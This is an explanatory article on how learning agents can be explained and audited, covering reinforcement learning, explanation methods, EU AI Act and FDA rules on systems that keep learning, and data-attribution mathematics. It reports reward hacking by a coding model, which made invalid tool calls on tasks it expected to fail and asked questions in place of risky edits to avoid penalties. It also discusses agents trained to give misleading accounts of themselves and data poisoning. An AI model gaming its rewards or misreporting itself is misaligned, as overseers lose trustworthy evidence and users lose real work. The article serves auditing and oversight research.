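# Explaining and auditing how adaptive agents learn, and whether the explanations survive manipulation

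## Learning agents and what it means to explain or audit them

An adaptive agent is a computer system that acts in an environment and whose behaviour changes lastingly because of what happens to it there. This lasting change is called adaptation. Game-playing programs, robots and coding assistants that run on large language models can all be adaptive agents. Explaining an adaptive agent means giving a person a true account of its behaviour or of the learning that produced it. Auditing an adaptive agent means checking claims about it against evidence, and the auditor must not be the developer. Both tasks are harder when the agent keeps learning, because an account that is correct today may be out of date next month.

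### The reinforcement learning loop

The usual formal description of a learning agent comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. At each time step t, the agent observes a state s_t (a board position, a camera image, a user's request), takes an action a_t and receives a reward r_t, a single number that scores the outcome. The environment then moves to a new state and the cycle repeats. The agent's policy, π(a | s), gives the probability that it takes action a in state s. In most modern agents the policy is a neural network, and its weights are the numbers that determine its behavior. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected value of the return, r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + …, where the discount factor γ, at most 1, sets how much later rewards count.

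Nobody tells the agent which action was right, so it has to try actions and see what happens. Ordinary machine learning assumes independent examples from one fixed source, but here the agent's actions shape the data that arrive next, as *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) points out.

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) works through a minimal example of the loop, a gambling problem with two arms. The policy is one number θ, the probability of pulling arm 1. When arm 1 pays out, the agent updates by the rule logit(θ_new) = logit(θ) + η/θ, where logit(θ) = ln(θ/(1 − θ)) and η is a step size. If θ = 0.5 and η = 0.5, a single win moves the logit from 0 to 1 and θ from 0.5 to about 0.73. The agent is then less likely to pull the other arm and gather evidence about it, so one lucky pull has changed both the agent and the data it will see. Rege says some language-model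 training has the same structure, namely the later stages in which new data depend on the current policy.

The loop also runs inside commercial products. Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains its coding model Composer on its users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the cycle. The company serves a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training), gathers billions of tokens of interaction with it, converts users' responses into rewards and adjusts all the weights. It then tests whether the new version is worse in unexpected ways and deploys it if the tests go well. Each cycle takes about five hours, so a week-long audit would span more than thirty versions of the model.

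### Where adaptation resides

Retraining the weights is only one way to change an agent. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) locates changes in the model, its prompts and memory, its tools, and the architecture that connects these parts. The following list also includes the text of the current task.

| Place | What changes | Does it outlast the task? |
|---|---|---|
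| Weights | The numbers inside the network | Yes, unless the system resets them |
| Memory | Stored facts, notes and records of earlier attempts | Yes, until something overwrites or deletes them |
| Prompts | Standing instructions that the model receives with each task | Yes, if the system saves the revised version |
| Skills | Programs and tools that the agent has written or refined for reuse | Yes |
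| Architecture | The order of model calls, or the division of work among several agents | Yes, if the system keeps the new arrangement |
| Current context | The text before the model during one task, including its own earlier steps | No, unless something copies it into memory |

The location of a change does not alone determine how long it lasts. Gao and colleagues describe a method in which an agent meets a difficult case, generates a practice example, makes a small update to its weights, and resets them when the task ends. Conversely, a remark in the current context can be saved to permanent memory. Gao and colleagues count an update as self-evolution only if, among other things, it has a lasting effect on the policy, which excludes following an instruction once.

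In their notation, the policy is π_θ with θ = (ψ, C), where ψ is the underlying model and C is its context (prompts and memory). An agent can therefore acquire a new policy without any change to ψ, and an auditor who compared the weight files from before and after would find no difference.

### Four terms and a hard case

Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds that some authors distinguish interpretability from explainability while others use the words interchangeably. The distinction is worth keeping because a system can have one property and lack the other.

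*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines transparency as the availability of information about a system, including its design, its data, how it reaches decisions and where people use it. It defines auditability as the capacity of a system, including the processes that build and maintain it, to undergo systematic and independent evaluation against a set standard. *Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) defines interpretability as the degree to which a person can understand the system's internal mechanisms, which mostly concerns developers, researchers and auditors. It defines explainability as the capacity to give reasons for an output in terms meaningful to the people who use the system or are affected by its decisions. The paper also uses "transparency" as an umbrella term for the other three, which makes the case below less clear.

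Suppose, as the most favourable case, that a developer publishes every weight of a large model along with its training code and datasets. The makers of a few models, such as OLMo and Apertus, largely do this, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that most models people call open source come without their training code or datasets.

The model is transparent by almost any standard. The standard in *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), for instance, is disclosed parameters and observable features such as filters and tool calls. But the model is not interpretable in the way source code is, which programmers write for other people to read. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) points out that weights have no clear semantic link to behaviour, and that the training data are too vast for anyone to inspect in depth. As for explainability, anyone with the weights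 can compute a post-hoc explanation, an account worked out after the fact for a model that nobody designed to be understood, but having the weights does not reveal whether that account is right.

The model is only partly auditable. An examiner can use a digital fingerprint to confirm that she has the published file, run the model on tests and probe its internals, but she cannot practically confirm that its weights came from the published data. She could check ordinary software by rebuilding it from source and comparing the two programs bit by bit. That doesn't work here because two training runs of a large model on the same data give different weights, and very few organisations could pay for the second run. Zingg and colleagues report that techniques for verifying a training run have worked on models of about a billion parameters but are not yet efficient enough for the largest ones. Even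 when the weights and data are published, the public must therefore trust the developer about where the model came from.

That gap limits the study of learning in particular. Open weights are enough for much research into what a model computes, but the final weights don't record how training produced them. According to *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026), answering questions about the role of training data often requires some combination of the data, intermediate checkpoints and gradients (the quantities used to adjust each weight during training).

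Conversely, a developer may publish nothing and still keep logs, trace its data and open both to an independent examiner. Verma and colleagues hold that a system can be auditable whether or not it is inherently transparent or explainable, but they also list the opacity of complex models among the main technical obstacles to auditing.

### Three questions about one agent

Someone who asks for an explanation of an adaptive agent may want to know why it took a particular action, how it came to behave as it does, or what it may become. Two episodes from Composer's training, both reported by Jackson and colleagues, show how much the answers can differ.

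Composer works by calling tools, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded any training example that contained an invalid call, so these examples could never bring a negative reward. As a result, the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples. The explanation for a single invalid call is that something about the task marked it as one where failure was likely. Explaining how the agent came to behave this way requires knowing about the discard rule. No study of the single decision would uncover that rule, because it was in the company's data pipeline and not in the model.

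In the other episode, part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made to users' code. The model began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalized for code it did not write. Asking is often right, and a user who saw one such question would have had no complaint. But the reward function never discouraged the habit, however frequent it became, and without intervention the rate of editing would have dropped steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. One checkpoint shows neither the reward nor the direction of change across versions, and the agent's future behavior depended on both.

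Raza and colleagues offer a different set of user questions: why did I get this result, how did the agent arrive at it, and what does it mean for me? The second question covers the plans, tool calls and memory lookups of one run. An agent could answer all three correctly without describing its training history.

### Which methods answer which question

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) sorts the many techniques for explaining reinforcement learning agents into three families, according to the part of the agent they explain.

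Feature importance methods explain an action by identifying what in the current state affected it. One technique blurs a patch of the agent's input image and measures how much the policy's output changes. Another trains a small decision tree to imitate the policy network. A person can read the tree, but it only approximates the policy.

The family that Milani and colleagues call "learning process and MDP" contains different kinds of methods. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor.) Some methods split the reward into named parts before training, R(s,a) = Σ_c R_c(s,a). The action value Q(s,a), the expected return after taking action a in state s, then splits in the same way, and one can see, for example, that a simulated car braked because of the safety term even though the speed term favoured not braking. This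 is useful, but it again explains why the agent acted, not how it came to behave that way. Only the methods that identify influential training experiences address how, and the survey's table of representative work lists just two of them. More have appeared since, such as *D'BEAST* (2026), which traces a driving agent's decisions to penalised experiences in its training log by replaying the log exactly, except with either one update or only its penalty removed.

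Policy-level methods summarise behaviour over long stretches. Some pick out the states where the choice of action matters most, scoring each state by I(s) = max_a Q(s,a) − min_a Q(s,a), and show a person what the agent does there. Others group similar states and draw the agent's typical behaviour as a graph. Such a summary helps to predict how the current policy will act in future situations, but not how further experience will change the policy. This leaves no family of explanation methods devoted to what the agent may become.

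*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), a newer and much larger review, also has no category for explanations of how an agent learns. It covers more than 250 papers and notes that the field has no agreed taxonomy. It classifies methods by whether they explain a policy, a sequence of interactions or a single action, all of which concern an agent that is already trained.

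Feature importance and policy-level explanations can often be computed for a finished agent, but Milani and colleagues note that learning-process explanations generally require extra information or extra learning during training, so they can't be produced afterwards. An examiner who arrives after training can still investigate why the agent acts as it does, but whether she can find out how it came to act that way depends on what the developer chose to record.

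### Faithful explanations and people who gain from false ones

A convincing explanation can still be wrong. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. The paper describes a hypothetical system that highlights words in a text to explain its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users would soon do better with these highlights than without them because sensible-looking highlights accompany correct answers, even though none of the highlights reflects the model's reasoning.

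Therefore, neither users' approval nor their improved performance can establish that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg add that people cannot judge faithfulness by eye, because if they already understood the model, they would not need the explanation. They also think perfect faithfulness is impossible, because any explanation simplifies, and they call for measuring how faithful an explanation is. The same standard applies to learning. An account of how an agent acquired a habit is faithful to the extent that it names the experiences and rewards that actually produced the habit.

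Unfaithful explanations do the most harm when someone benefits from them. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) contrasts two settings. In the first, engineers debugging their own model share one goal, and a misleading explanation helps none of them. In the second, an adversarial context, a bank must explain a refused loan to an applicant who may contest it, so the bank has reason to prefer an explanation that is hard to challenge. For learning agents, the term "adversarial context" has to be slightly broader, covering any situation in which whoever supplies the explanation, or the data behind it, gains by misleading whoever receives it. A threat model specifies who might mislead, what they can change and what they can see. Three adversaries matter for adaptive agents.

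One is an outsider who tampers with the agent's experience without access to the training process, and who may not know whether a planted document or interaction will be used. Zingg and colleagues describe a poisoner of this kind who controls only a small fraction of the data. When a product learns from its users, as Composer does, every user supplies some of the experience. Even if the developer is honest and its explanation of a given action is faithful, the behaviour may still serve someone else.

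Another is the provider, the company that built or deploys the agent, which can choose the explanation method, its settings and the examples shown. A developer acting in bad faith can do more, since it also controls the training data, the pipeline and the released weights.

The remaining adversary is the agent itself, when its training has rewarded misleading accounts. This can happen without malice from people or intent in the agent. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a mild form, in which a text generator that learns from human-written explanations produces the kind of explanations people write, with no guarantee that they match the model's reasoning. If rewards depend on whether a reader approves of the account, training favours whatever wins approval, much as Composer's training favoured broken tool calls once they went unpenalised. Such an agent cannot edit its training data or choose the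 auditor's methods, but it writes its own account and, where it has a lasting memory to write to, part of the record that an auditor will later read.

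## What the law asks of systems that keep learning

An examiner who arrives after training depends on the developer's records, and a law can require records that the developer would not otherwise keep. The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires such records for systems it classes as high-risk. Some of these systems are regulated products, such as many medical devices, or safety components of such products. The rest are used for purposes listed in Annex III of the Act, including recruitment, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. Coding assistants such as Composer fall into neither group.

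The Act divides its duties mainly between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. When a retailer buys a program that ranks job applicants, the vendor is the provider and the retailer is the deployer.

### Duties about decisions and duties about learning

| Provision | What it requires | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | The system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime | Single uses, though a long series of them can expose a change |
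| Article 13 | Deployers must be able to interpret the output, and the instructions must disclose any changes the provider planned in advance | Single decisions, apart from that disclosure |
| Article 15 | The provider must eliminate or reduce feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs | The learning |
| Article 43(4) | Learned changes need no new assessment if the provider determined and documented them in advance | The learning |
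| Article 72 | The provider must collect and analyse data on performance for as long as the system is in use | The learning, through its effects |
| Article 86 | The deployer must explain a decision to the person it affects | A single decision |

Article 15 contains the Act's most direct rule about learning, which concerns feedback loops. For example, a hiring program creates a feedback loop when it learns from records of past hires who were chosen from its own shortlists. The same article requires measures against data poisoning where appropriate, so it also covers outsiders who tamper with an agent's experience.

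Monitoring under Article 72 has to catch what the provider did not foresee. Recital 155, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, gives the risks of systems that continue to learn as one reason for the duty. (Recitals explain a law's purpose but do not bind by themselves.)

None of the six provisions requires anyone to explain how a system came to behave as it does. The explanation duties cover only the decision, and the duties about learning require limits, monitoring and mitigation. Article 12 comes closest to requiring a training record, but it covers events in the system's operation. A provider can comply without saving each checkpoint or the experience that produced it, and without letting outsiders verify the log.

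### From when the duties apply

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that these dates are fixed, regardless of when the standards appear.

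The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which include Articles 12, 13 and 15. Articles 43, 72 and 86 are outside those sections, so they formally keep the general date of 2 August 2026. But Section 1 contains the rules that decide which systems count as high-risk, and until those rules apply, these three articles presumably have little effect.

Under recital 39 of the European Union's amending regulation, a high-risk system already on sale before the relevant date also stays exempt as long as its design is unchanged. If the design changes significantly, the full rules apply. The law firm Cooley notes a separate deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

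For a system that learns, much depends on whether retraining counts as a change in "design". Suppose a vendor starts selling a hiring program in November 2027 and retrains it every month. Each retraining changes the weights but not the code or the architecture. Recital 39 contains no rule for learned changes. If retraining does not alter the design, the program could adapt for years without Articles 12 or 15 applying to it.

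### When a learned change needs a new assessment

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most Annex III uses, including recruitment, the provider does this assessment itself. The assessment covers only the system as it was at the time, so the Act needs a rule for later changes.

That rule depends on the term "substantial modification". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, reproduces the definition from Article 3(23). A change made after the system is on the market is substantial if it was not foreseen or planned in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. A substantially modified system counts as a new one and needs a new conformity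 assessment. Anyone other than the original provider who makes such a change takes on the provider's duties.

Read literally, this could require a fresh assessment whenever a learning system learned something important. Article 43(4), whose wording SpringLex (2024) reproduces, makes an exception. It applies in these steps:

1. The system is high-risk and is already on the market or in use.
2. It continues to learn, which the European Commission's *Recital 128* page explains as automatically adapting how it carries out its functions.
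3. The provider determined the changes to the system and its performance in advance, at the moment of the initial conformity assessment.
4. The technical documentation contains those changes under point 2(f) of Annex IV.

A change that meets all four conditions is not a substantial modification. If the third or fourth condition fails, the general definition applies. An undocumented learned change therefore doesn't automatically trigger a new assessment, but somebody has to establish that it didn't affect the system's compliance or alter its purpose.

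The fourth condition requires more than a notice that the system will learn. According to the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, point 2(f) requires a detailed description of the pre-determined changes, together with the technical solutions that keep the system compliant throughout. Point 2(g) adds dated and signed test reports, including reports on those changes. The changes have not happened by the initial assessment, so these tests can examine the update procedure, or trial versions it produced, but not the versions people will later use.

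### Can a provider describe in advance what a system will learn?

The exception is based on the assumption that a provider can say beforehand what its system may learn. A provider can specify the learning procedure in advance, including which data the system will learn from, how often it will update and by what algorithm. It can also set limits, such as a minimum accuracy. But it usually cannot say what the system will learn within those limits, because that depends on data nobody has seen.

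Cursor itself designed Composer's training cycle, but even an exact description of that cycle would not have included the model's later tendency to make invalid tool calls.

So the exception protects people only as well as the documented limits do. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank on regulation, interprets Article 43(4) as requiring changes to stay within the limits set in the risk assessment, since changes beyond them could create new risks. It also notes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the scope of the initial assessment. If a vendor wrote that "the model will retrain on recent applications and its accuracy may vary", that description would cover nearly any change. I would be surprised if Annex IV's demand for detail allowed such loose wording, but where the provider assesses itself, no outsider has to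 read the document before the product goes on sale.

In CERRE's first case, a retailer uses a high-risk program to rank applicants for entry-level jobs, and its HR department periodically retrains the program on the latest twelve months of applications. The kind of data and the purpose stay the same, but results may shift between demographic groups. Suppose two groups are of equal size and the program at first misjudges 10% of each. After retraining, it misjudges 5% of one group and 15% of the other. The overall error rate is still 10%, so a plan that sets limits only on overall accuracy would not catch the change.

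Limits for each group would detect it, and Annex IV requires the documentation to cover accuracy for specific groups. Checking those limits requires data on who belongs to which group, which can be sensitive personal data such as ethnic origin. Article 4a, which the European Union added in 2026, lets providers and deployers process such data to detect and correct bias where strictly necessary. It does not require the retailer to check for bias. The data must be deleted once the bias has been corrected or the retention period ends, so it may no longer be available if the bias returns in a later version.

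Small changes can also add up. If the plan let the gap between the groups grow by one percentage point at each monthly retraining, the gap could grow by twelve points in a year without any update breaking the limit. CERRE suggests that the AI Office, the Commission's body for AI, could periodically reassess whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification. It offers this only as a possible backstop, to be weighed against the burden on companies, and recommends that routine changes generally stay outside the regime. (Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the paper's series, though CERRE says they are not responsible for its content.) A simpler safeguard would be to compare every version with the one originally assessed, which would reveal the drift as soon as it passed the limit.

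### When the effect appears in another system

In CERRE's second case the description of the change may be perfectly good. A hospital uses four high-risk systems from different vendors:

- System A estimates a patient's risk before surgery.
- System B suggests doses of anaesthetic and takes A's rating into account.
- System C watches patients on the ward and raises an alarm if they deteriorate. Its alarm threshold is tighter for patients whom A rates as high-risk.
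- System D helps to allocate beds and plan discharges, partly from C's estimates.

The vendor of System A recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. A change plan declared beforehand covers the update, so the update alone is probably not a substantial modification. But if the new version moves some elderly patients from the high-risk class to the low-risk class, System C loosens its threshold for them, although its vendor tested it with the old ratings. Those patients could deteriorate further before an alarm sounds, even though A has improved and nobody has changed C.

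Here the advance description fails because it covers only one product. Annex IV does require documentation of how a system interacts with other AI systems, and under recital 155 monitoring should include such interactions where relevant. However, CERRE finds that the Act largely does not specify how companies along the chain should notify one another of modifications. The vendor of C may learn of the update only when its own system's performance falls.

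The European Commission could settle some of this in the guidelines on substantial modification that Article 96 requires it to issue. Its *Article 96* page shows no deadline for them. The Commission planned them for 2026, according to its *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, but CERRE's paper, written around June 2026, still described them as forthcoming. Draft guidelines from May 2026 cover classification instead. According to the summary in Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, they treat several AI systems as one if their joint outputs materially influence an individual decision. If the same approach applied to modifications, the hospital's chain would have to be reassessed as a whole, but it would still be unclear which of the four vendors, or the hospital, had to do it.

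### The American plan for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) works from the same premise but applies a stricter check at the start. Since a change in the law in December 2022, a medical device maker can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell the device. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out the planned changes without a new application for each.

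The FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, finalised in December 2024, recommends that a plan have three parts. The first describes the specific modifications the maker intends. The second is a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, covering data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the modifications, including their combined effect. The guidance covers both updates that a device makes automatically and those that engineers make by hand.

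The protocol deals with the unpredictability of learning better than a forecast could, because the maker only has to know which tests the next version must pass before release, not what it will have learned. For the retailer's hiring program, an equivalent protocol could require every retrained version to stay within an error limit for each group, on test data kept apart from the training data. The Act's point 2(f) allows for such a protocol but does not specify one.

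The FDA also reviews the plan itself before the device goes on sale, whereas the vendor of a hiring program in the EU generally approves its own description. The EU's approach to medical devices is closer to the FDA's, because an independent body assesses many of them. Neither approach fully covers the hospital case, because an FDA plan also centres on the maker's own device and System C belongs to somebody else.

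### What an explanation of one decision must contain

European law on explaining decisions is more developed, because the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check, and the customer wanted to know how the check worked.

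The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every computational step is enough. Telling her to what extent different personal data would have changed the result might suffice. If the company claims the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

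The words "actually applied" set a standard close to faithfulness, which a post-hoc explanation may not meet. They also matter for any model that keeps learning, because if the company has retrained its model since the refusal, an explanation computed from the current version may describe principles the company never applied to this customer. To find out how different data would have affected the decision, the company needs the version that made it, or a record good enough to reconstruct that version.

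Article 86 of the AI Act, which RGPD reproduces in *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, gives a person the right to demand from the deployer clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers Annex III systems other than those for critical infrastructure, and only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. AlgoSoc published an argument that the right may have limited practical effect because the GDPR right overshadows it. The consumer organisation BEUC is more hopeful, and insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

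When a system keeps learning, the grounds for challenging a decision may lie in how training changed the system. Suppose the retailer's program rejects an applicant in June whom the April version would have shortlisted. She can ask which elements decided her case, and may learn that a gap in her employment counted against her. Neither right clearly entitles her to know that the program began to penalise such gaps after its retraining in May, or which applications led to that change.

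## Tracing a learned behaviour to the experiences that caused it

Even if the rejected applicant had a right to know which applications led the retailer's program to penalise employment gaps, someone would still have to identify them. Data attribution methods attempt this by estimating how much a given piece of training experience contributed to a behaviour. Researchers designed most of these methods for models that learn from a fixed dataset, and they don't fully account for cases where an agent's own behaviour determines what it learns from next.

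### From retraining to gradients

The most direct method is to train the model again without the experience in question and compare. Let θ be the weights after ordinary training, θ′ the weights after training without example z, and f a measure of the behaviour, such as the probability of rejecting a certain applicant. The leave-one-out effect of z is

LOO(z) = f(θ′) − f(θ).

If the rejection probability falls when z is left out of training, z contributed to the rejection. Testing every example this way in a dataset of a million takes a million extra training runs, and more if the runs are repeated to separate each example's effect from chance.

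The influence function replaces retraining with calculus. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, took it from robust statistics and applied it to modern machine learning. The idea is to ask how the trained weights would shift if z counted slightly more, by an amount ε, in the loss (the error that training minimises). *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) gives the answer as

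dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

The gradient ∇L(z, θ) lists how steeply the loss on z rises with each weight. H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, averaged over the training examples. Deleting z from a set of n examples corresponds to ε = −1/n, so the deletion changes the loss on a test case by about

(1/n) ∇L(test, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

A positive value means that the model would do worse on the test case without z.

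A toy model shows how the approximation improves with more data. Suppose we fit a single number to the data points 1, 2 and 6 by least squares, which gives their mean, 3. With a loss of half the squared distance, H is 1 and the gradient for the point 6 is 3 − 6 = −3. The formula predicts that deleting this point moves the fit by −1, to 2, but the fit actually moves to 1.5. With 300 points, the predicted shift would be within about a third of one percent of the true one.

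For a network with a billion weights, the matrix H would have 10¹⁸ entries. Koh and Liang's implementation avoids building it by using only gradients and products of H with a vector. A harder problem is that the derivation assumes the loss is smooth and bowl-shaped and that training has reached the bottom. Koh and Liang found the approximation still useful for neural networks, even though they don't meet these assumptions. According to later work cited by Rege, practical influence calculations often approximate something other than leave-one-out retraining.

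TracIn, which Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, follows the training run instead of analysing its endpoint. When the model takes one training step on z with step size η, the loss on a test case falls by approximately

η ∇L(test, θ) · ∇L(z, θ).

Learning from z also helps on the test case if the two gradients point in similar directions, and hurts if they point in opposite directions. TracIn adds up the dot products of these gradients over every step that used z, without needing a Hessian.

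In practice nobody saves the weights at every step, so the usual version adds up the products at a few checkpoints. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that this can make the estimate less accurate. A provider could also choose the checkpoints to suit itself. The ideal version assumes that each step uses a single example, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls unrealistic because training that way would be far too slow.

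An examiner can therefore use TracIn only if the developer kept checkpoints, which the AI Act does not require. TracIn also scores only experiences used in training, so it could not have traced Composer's invalid tool calls to the examples that Cursor discarded.

### Two questions about one experience

Both methods treat the rest of the training data as given, which is wrong when there is a feedback loop. If one application had not influenced the retailer's program in May, its June shortlists might have been different, and so might the hiring records it learned from in July. There are then two things one could mean by the effect of that application:

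- The replay counterfactual is what the agent would have become without the experience if all its later experience had stayed the same.
- The interventional counterfactual is what the agent would have become without the experience if the changed agent had then gathered its own later experience.

An engineer who wants to know how a record changed the weights during the actual training run needs the replay answer. *D'BEAST* gives this kind of answer by replaying a driving agent's log with one update removed. An auditor who wants to know whether the agent would have acquired a habit without that record needs the interventional answer.

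Rege makes both precise by attaching a weight to each experience. A weight of 1 means the agent learns from the experience normally, and a weight of 0 means it still has the experience but does not update on it. Changing the weight leaves the agent's earlier history unchanged. Each weight applies to a single occurrence rather than a type of example, because the same interaction can have different effects early and late in training.

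Suppose the weight changes by a small amount ε. Let c be a possible continuation, meaning one complete sequence of later experiences, let Q(c) be its probability, and let F(c) be the final value of the behaviour if c happens. The expected outcome is the sum of Q(c)F(c) over all continuations. Both factors depend on ε, so the product rule gives

interventional influence = Σ Q(c) F′(c) + Σ Q′(c) F(c),

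where the primes denote rates of change with ε. The sum containing F′ is the average replay influence: the data stay put and the learner moves through them differently. The sum containing Q′ is a correction for the change in which data the learner is likely to meet. With a fixed dataset, Q′ is zero and both questions have the same answer.

A later round adds to the correction only if the experience still affects the learner, this changes the new data, and the changed data affect the final behaviour. Rege bounds the correction by multiplying measures of these effects, so it can be large only when all of them are substantial.

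### A bandit with opposite answers

The two-armed gambling problem shows how much the two answers can differ. The update rule is the same as before, and the policy is the probability of pulling the better arm. A win on the other arm lowers the policy's log-odds (logit) by the step size divided by the probability of pulling that arm, and a pull that pays nothing leaves the policy unchanged.

In this example, the better arm always wins and the other wins 90% of the time. The policy starts at 0.4, and in round 1 the agent pulls the better arm and wins. With a step size of 0.162, the log-odds rise by 0.162/0.4 = 0.405, which brings the policy to 0.5. In round 2 the step size is 2, and there are three possible outcomes. The last column shows how fast the final policy changes per unit of log-odds added to the round 2 policy, with the pull and its result held fixed.

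| Round 2 | Probability | Final policy | Rate of change, data frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better arm pays | 0.50 | 0.982 | −0.018 |
| Other arm pays | 0.45 | 0.018 | −0.018 |
| Other arm pays nothing | 0.05 | 0.500 | +0.250 |

The probability-weighted average of the rates is about −0.004. By this calculation, the round 1 win slightly weakened the agent's preference for the better arm.

The negative rates come from the division in the update rule. When a policy already favours the better arm, a win on that arm moves the policy towards it less, and a win on the other arm moves the policy away from it more. At a policy of 0.5 and a step size of 2, adding one unit of log-odds before round 2 lowers the update by two units, so the agent finishes one unit lower. The initial advantage lasts only when the other arm gives no reward.

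The frozen calculation doesn't account for the first win also making the agent more likely to pull the better arm in round 2. That probability rises by 0.25 per unit of log-odds, and the average final policy is 0.982 after the better arm and 0.066 after the other. The correction is therefore 0.25 × (0.982 − 0.066), or about +0.229, which brings the total to about +0.225.

These are rates for small changes, but removing the whole update gives the same signs. The agent would then enter round 2 with a policy of 0.4. The expected final policy would rise from 0.524 to 0.525 if the round 2 data were frozen at their original probabilities, but fall to 0.433 if the agent gathered its own data. The win therefore raised the expected final policy by about nine percentage points, while replay wrongly implies that the win lowered it slightly.

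Rege's main text attributes such reversals to an unrewarded pull that drives the learner towards the better arm. But under the paper's update rule, a zero reward changes nothing, so this explanation cannot be right. The proof in the appendix starts from a rewarded pull, as the example here does.

### When logs are enough

Rege proves that replays cannot, in general, determine the interventional answer, even if we know the probability of every continuation in the original process and the result of replaying the changed learner through each one.

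The proof constructs a family of environments that look identical to such a person:

1. Learning has two rounds. In ordinary training the learner's state after round 1 is 0. If the weight of the first experience changes by ε, the state is ε.
2. Round 2 produces a 1 with probability σ(γ × state), and otherwise a 0. Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and γ is a number that describes how the environment responds to the learner.
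3. The final behaviour equals the round 2 result.

In ordinary training the state is 0, so a 1 appears with probability σ(0) = ½ whatever γ is. Replay cannot reveal γ either, because it freezes the round 2 result, and the final behaviour is just that result. But the interventional influence is γ/4, so it is +1 in an environment with γ = 4 and −1 in one with γ = −4, even though the replay information is the same in both. That information doesn't include how the environment would have responded to a learner that training never produced.

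Logs can suffice if the learner affects its future data only through its actions. Rege calls this the action-only class. New situations and rewards may depend on anything in the recorded history, including past actions, but not directly on the learner's internal state. One can then reweight the original continuations by how much more or less likely the changed policy would have been to take the same actions:

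weight of a continuation = product over later rounds of π_changed(a | s) / π_original(a | s).

The bandit belongs to this class. Without the round 1 update, the agent would have pulled the better arm with probability 0.4 instead of 0.5, so continuations with that pull get a weight of 0.8 and the others get 1.2. Weighting the replayed outcomes this way gives 0.433, the correct interventional answer.

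This requires the update rule, the action probabilities and a way to evaluate the final policy. The original policy must also have had some chance of taking every action sequence that the changed policy might take. The theorem concerns the whole distribution of possible logs, but a developer usually has the log of only one run. Over a long run, the weights become extreme. For example, if each of 100 later rounds contributed a factor of 1.2, a single log would have a weight of about 80 million.

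A commercial agent may fall outside the class. For example, a company might send harder requests to whichever version of its coding assistant scores best on an internal test. The assistant's weights then affect its future data through the test. If the log does not record how the company assigns requests, an auditor cannot reconstruct which requests a different version would have received.

### Why small steps help

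The estimates for the bandit differ so much because one win in round 2 moves the policy from 0.5 to either 0.98 or 0.02. If the round 2 step size is 0.1 instead of 2, the frozen effect becomes +0.224 and the correction +0.024. Replay then gives the right sign and about nine tenths of the total effect.

Rege proves a general version for two-armed bandits of this type. If the policy stays between c and 1 − c and no step size exceeds c/(1 − c), the gap between interventional and average replay influence is at most proportional to the square of the step size. Replay influence usually shrinks only in proportion to the step size, so average replay influence approximates interventional influence well when the steps are small enough.

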